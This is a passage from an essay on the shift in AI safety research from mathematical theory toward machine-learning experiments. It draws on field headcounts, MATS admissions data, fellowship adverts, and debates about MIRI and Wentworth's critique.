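*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that there are 604 full-time-equivalent researchers at 67 active organisations, about twice its author's estimate for 2022. The author made an intuitive guess for each organisation after looking at its staff page, LinkedIn and recent research. Adding up the entries by type of work gives these totals.

| Type of work | Full-time equivalents, 2025 | Share |
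| --- | --- | --- |
| Miscellaneous, mostly experimental | 190 | 31% |
| Interpretability | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluations | 100 | 17% |
| Safety of language models | 82 | 14% |
| AI security and control | 32 | 5% |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 29 | 5% |
| Agent foundations and other theory | 13 | 2% |
| Other | 36 | 6% |

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a trained model, and evaluators measure what a model can do and how it behaves, so both need a model to work on.

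The count puts each organisation in a single category, so it misses theorists who work at organisations in other categories, and some interpretability groups do a lot of mathematics. But even if there were three times as many theorists as counted, they would make up less than 7% of the field.

The number of theorists has hardly fallen. MIRI had seven technical researchers in 2016. Theory organisations had 13 people in 2025, excluding MIRI, which is classed as having left technical research for advocacy in 2024. So the skill mix seems to have changed mostly because newcomers ran experiments, and much less because theorists gave up proofs. Some of the newcomers joined early practitioners. Krueger, Steinhardt and Evans had all trained models before 2017, and they led groups with a total of 27 researchers, about twice as many as all the theory organisations together.

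The figures for earlier years are less reliable because the author's model assumed that every organisation had always been as large as it was in 2025. The model gave about 50 researchers in 2015, but a reader who had been around at the time remembered at most 30, and the author agreed that 50 was too high. Growth from 30 people to 604 in ten years would be about 35% a year, compared with the published rate of 21%. Another reader noticed that the author had always revised upwards, and suggested that the 2025 figure might also be far too low.

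Counts of safety staff at the large laboratories depend heavily on how safety work is defined. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, wrote that the people working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Mint's version of her column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, reports that Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, identified 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Glass.ai's count of 119 at Anthropic is higher than the 40 in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, partly because Glass.ai included security work and temporary fellows. Three of the laboratories said the estimates were too low but declined to give their own.

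None of these counts records what people trained in, so the share of machine learning practitioners in the later field is unknown, though the type of work suggests it is large.

### Degrees and admissions

In the early 2020s, Nonlinear, an organisation that supports AI safety projects, interviewed eleven people in or near the field. All had studied science, technology or mathematics at university, most often computer science or mathematics. Three had dropped out of doctoral programmes. Almost all the others had a doctorate or were working on one, often in machine learning. The eleven were not a random sample, and one did not claim to be a safety researcher.

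Nonlinear's advice to newcomers differed a lot from MIRI's 2014 study guide. Nonlinear recommended linear algebra, probability, calculus and a course on machine learning, and said that anyone who wanted to run experiments should be able to train and debug models. It also warned against a "math rabbit hole", where difficult mathematics feels like progress, but said that people who preferred theory still needed broad mathematical knowledge.

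Many later entrants had fewer formal qualifications than MIRI's recruits of 2014 to 2016, half of whom had doctorates. MATS is a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers. In a 2024 survey of its former fellows, *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* found that 20% had a doctorate, another 40% had a master's degree and the remaining 40% had at most a bachelor's. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report that 48% of the 63 fellows in the winter 2023–24 cohort were still studying for a degree.

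The fellowship's admissions figures also show that most of the demand was for experiments. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) reports 2,203 applicants and 126 offers for the summer 2026 cohort. Applicants could choose several tracks. Of those who received offers, 107 had chosen the empirical track and 36 had chosen theory, so at most 19 had chosen theory but not empirical work.

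MATS scored applicants to the empirical track with this formula:

score = 0.50 R + 0.35 T + 0.15 S

R stands for research skills, T for technical execution and S for soft skills. Machine learning engineering made up half of T, software engineering 30% and mathematics 20%. Mathematics therefore counted for 7% of the total, compared with 17.5% for machine learning engineering. MATS also multiplied R by 0.6 if an applicant's experience was far from the work they wanted to do. An applicant with 80 out of 100 for research skills would lose 16 points from their total, more than twice as many as a perfect mathematics score could add.

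This formula applied to only one track, and mentors made the final choices. In a separate analysis, MATS (2026) found that interpretability mentors weighted mathematics heavily, while control and oversight mentors preferred software engineering and soft skills. Even experimental groups therefore wanted different skills depending on their work.

MATS also has the kind of data that MIRI's readers lacked when they argued about mathematics contests in 2012. Scores on a standard coding test predicted admission fairly well, with a random successful applicant outscoring a random unsuccessful one 70–78% of the time. But among those admitted, the scores barely correlated with mentors' later ratings. This suggests that, above some level, mentors cared about something the test didn't measure. Coding ability could still have mattered, because most applicants with poor scores weren't admitted and so were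 never rated.

### An experimental laboratory and a theory group

Applications for Anthropic's fellowships starting in May and July 2026 were due on 12 January 2026. Fellows would spend four months on an empirical project, usually with public models, and try to produce a paper. Applicants had to be fluent in Python and have a strong background in computer science, mathematics, physics, cybersecurity or a related field. Machine learning research experience was helpful but not required. A mathematician who could program was therefore eligible, but could not spend the fellowship only on proofs.

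The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit in Berkeley, advertised for theorists in 2023. ARC kept applications open until at least the end of August. It paused hiring in January 2024 and expected to resume later that year. The advertisement is more than two years older than Anthropic's and may not describe what ARC wants now.

ARC was looking for ways to train models to report their beliefs honestly. Its theorists wanted to explain a neural network's behaviour with arguments that a machine could check but that, unlike proofs, could turn out to be wrong. Such an argument might start by assuming that two events A and B are independent, so that

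P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

and drop the assumption if someone finds a connection between them. By 2023 this work had led to specific problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and ARC said it now had more need of people with a theoretical background. Applicants took a three-hour test of mathematics and computer science puzzles.

Anthropic and ARC both asked for the skills that their planned work required, as MIRI had done, but their founders' training may have influenced those plans. Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic, had run experiments for years, and Anthropic describes AI research as "an empirical science". Christiano, who led ARC's theory team, had trained in theoretical computer science.

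Christiano worked on experiments at OpenAI before he returned to theory. If he had worked on theory earlier only because he lacked practical skills and colleagues who could train models, we would expect him to have kept running experiments. His return is some of the best evidence from the field after 2017 that people choose a research style because of what they believe, although he may simply have enjoyed theory more.

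*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* expresses respect for Christiano but criticises his choice. It is very sceptical of trying to solve the alignment problem with elaborate proofs, because nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiments, "often via dumb hacks and intuitions". Christiano had worked with models himself. He and his critic disagreed about whether the history of making AI more capable is a good guide to making it safe.

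### Looking under the streetlight

In his 2024 post-mortem of the field, *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth made the opposite complaint to the one critics had made about MIRI. He thought most safety researchers chose problems on which they could make progress and avoided the ones that mattered most. He compared them to a drunk man who has lost his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth had hoped the field would settle on a productive framework, but now considered that hope basically dead.

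According to Nonlinear, Wentworth had worked as a data scientist for five years and became interested in the nature of agency during that time. In 2018 he left his start-up job, attended a MIRI summer fellowship and won a grant to study abstraction. He had some practical experience when he chose theory, so an inability to work with data can't explain his view.

Researchers often defend a modest project by saying it could become part of a larger solution. Wentworth answered that this is hard to achieve, because someone who doesn't know what the larger solution looks like has no easy way to design a part that fits it. He thought most of these researchers hadn't tried to.

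One reply denied that anyone could tell in advance which problems were central. When OpenAI's language model GPT-2 wrote a short story about unicorns in 2019, nobody knew whether this was a step towards general AI or just an amusing trick. A researcher who worked only on the problem that seemed clearly central might have ignored language models. Interpretability could turn out to be equally important, or it could be a dead end. This reply seems to deserve more weight than the one about partial solutions, because Wentworth's argument depends on knowing which problems are central. But it doesn't show that researchers choose their experiments well, and a field that accepted it could still have far too many people working on the same few convenient topics.

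Another researcher agreed with much of the criticism and found very little experimental work exciting, but even less theory. This researcher thought that people who shared a view of the problem did better work when they ran experiments than when they wrote theory. The comparison is useful because it holds beliefs roughly constant, but it was only one person's impression.

Theorists can also choose problems because they are tractable. Yudkowsky valued the Löbian obstacle partly because people could work on it, and the cancer researchers Fujimura studied also preferred doable problems. If Wentworth is right about the later field, more machine learning practitioners would have changed the bias in the early field's choice of problems without removing it.

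A reader of *The Field of AI Alignment* gave a different reason for the decline of theory. MIRI had pioneered agent foundations, so when it more or less declared defeat, many people concluded that every similar approach was doomed. They may have been wrong to generalise from one organisation, but if this is what happened, theory lost support because people's beliefs changed, and a change in skills isn't needed to explain it.

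### The argument over MIRI's 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Some criticism concerned their lack of practical experience. Clara Collier, reviewing the book in *Asterisk Magazine*, pointed out that Yudkowsky had once doubted that neural networks had much potential and had imagined hand-coded AI systems. The new book was about deep learning but reached the same conclusions. She thought some differences between the two kinds of system might weaken those conclusions, since the most capable systems learn from human writing and so absorb human values and ways of thinking.

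In an online discussion of MIRI, another critic went further and said that Yudkowsky had no training or engineering experience in deep learning. This critic considered the details of deep learning essential, arguing that the danger depended on whether it differed from human thinking in a way that made it deadly.

A MIRI employee replied that Yudkowsky had guessed wrongly about methods, but that the choice between hand-written AI and deep learning had never been central to his argument. The argument depended on how powerful a system was and how precisely people could specify its goals. Deep learning made specifying goals harder, since people train such systems without designing their inner workings. The employee compared the situation to a game against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person, where people can predict that it will win without being able to predict its moves.

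The chess comparison fairly answers people who think one wrong guess about methods refutes the whole argument. But people trust the prediction about Stockfish because Stockfish has a long record of winning, and superintelligence has no such record. A third participant noted that the book also went well beyond claiming that AI would be hard to make safe. It predicted that everyone would very probably die, and a claim that specific seems to need more detailed knowledge of the systems involved.

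Much of this dispute was about how dangerous AI is, which is a separate question from what kind of research would help. The employee granted that reliable safety might be possible with some designs but not others. If so, knowledge of current systems could matter a great deal when choosing research, even if it didn't change the basic warning.

A commenter who had worked on and off near machine learning since the 1990s drew the same distinction, doubting that MIRI had ever been a place where people systematically acquired hands-on knowledge of AI. MIRI's papers from the 2010s reminded the commenter of Cyc, a long-running attempt to build AI out of logical rules, and seemed to be based on the assumption that someone could make the inner workings of intelligence legible. The commenter said that anyone who put a camera and a gripper on a small robot would learn within a year how wrong that was.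 Another reader objected that Yudkowsky had criticised Cyc for years, and the commenter accepted the correction.

Yet the commenter thought MIRI was only somewhat too pessimistic about particular arguments, and far too optimistic about the chances of aligning AI at all. Practical experience had made this person doubt MIRI's methods, but they were still afraid. Steinhardt had similar doubts and fears in 2013.

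### Models, money and beliefs changed too

A comparison of 2013 with 2025 cannot isolate the effect of skills, because capable models probably both attracted students who already knew machine learning and made experiments more informative. In 2013 nobody had a language model capable enough to test for deception, so even a field made up entirely of machine learning practitioners might have written a lot of theory.

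The later field could also afford experiments. Anthropic offered its fellows $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for computing power and other research expenses, or about $127,000 per fellow over four months. At that rate, eight fellows would have cost more than MIRI's budget for 2014. Many experiments cost much less, and Anthropic's fellows mostly used models that anyone could download or use online.

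Beliefs about future AI had also changed, and they influenced what people chose to study. According to Nonlinear, Justin Shovelain began reading about AI risk around 2003 and took courses in computer science, mathematics and physics because he thought they would help. He later joined a MIRI fellowship. Stephen Casper read *Superintelligence* at university, more than a decade after Shovelain started, and switched from biology to statistics and machine learning. Both chose their subjects because of AI risk, but by Casper's time deep learning looked like the route to advanced AI.

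Their cases fit the idea that beliefs come before skills, though a sample of two successful recruits proves little. Others acquired the skills first. Ethan Perez, for example, competed in mathematics contests at school, studied computer science and enjoyed his first machine learning project, but moved towards safety only during his doctorate. The later field could recruit many people like him because machine learning had become popular, and they brought their experimental habits with them.

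### What happens when engineering gets cheap

Coding agents, AI systems that write and run software with little supervision, offer a better test of the skills explanation. Anthropic reported in "When AI builds itself" (June 2026) that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. If theorists avoid experiments mainly because they can't do the engineering, they should run more as agents take over that work. The increase should be smaller if they avoid experiments because they think the results would tell them little about superintelligence.

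There are a few signs of a shift. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes how an applicant with no machine learning experience on their CV won a place with OpenAI's safety team for autumn 2026. In a call with a September 2026 deadline, MATS welcomed technical researchers without such experience if they could show strong reasoning and research potential. But MATS (2026) had already said in January that many successful fellows came from mathematics, physics and other analytical fields, so its openness may have little to do with coding agents. Neither case shows a committed theorist changing direction.

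Employers' experience so far suggests that coding agents have not yet made the most important engineering skills easy to obtain. John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at the end of 2025 for MATS's *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital with more capacity?*. They reported that senior engineers got much more out of coding agents than junior ones did. Experienced people noticed an agent's bad designs, while beginners often accepted its code and built systems that later had to be rewritten. A mathematician with a coding agent can now start an experiment quickly, but may still not know why it failed.

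The organisations still mostly wanted "Iterators", who can run experiments quickly within an existing research programme. But most of the technical organisations expected "Connectors", who create new lines of research, to become more valuable within two years as AI took over more of the routine work. This change could help people with the conceptual skills that MIRI looked for. It would not necessarily lead to more theory, because Connectors can also invent new kinds of experiments.

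MIRI would have been the most interesting organisation to watch, but it had turned to advocacy by the time AI agents wrote most of a leading laboratory's code. ARC and the small agent foundations groups are the obvious substitutes, but nobody seems to have published how many experiments they run or whether AI agents have changed that number. AI systems are also getting better at mathematics. If proofs become easier as fast as experiments do, a theorist may have no new reason to switch to experiments, even if skills once determined the choice.

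A reader asked how well the predictions in MATS's previous hiring report, from 2024, had held up. MATS had not checked them systematically but thought they had been roughly right, and suggested revisiting the new predictions in two years.
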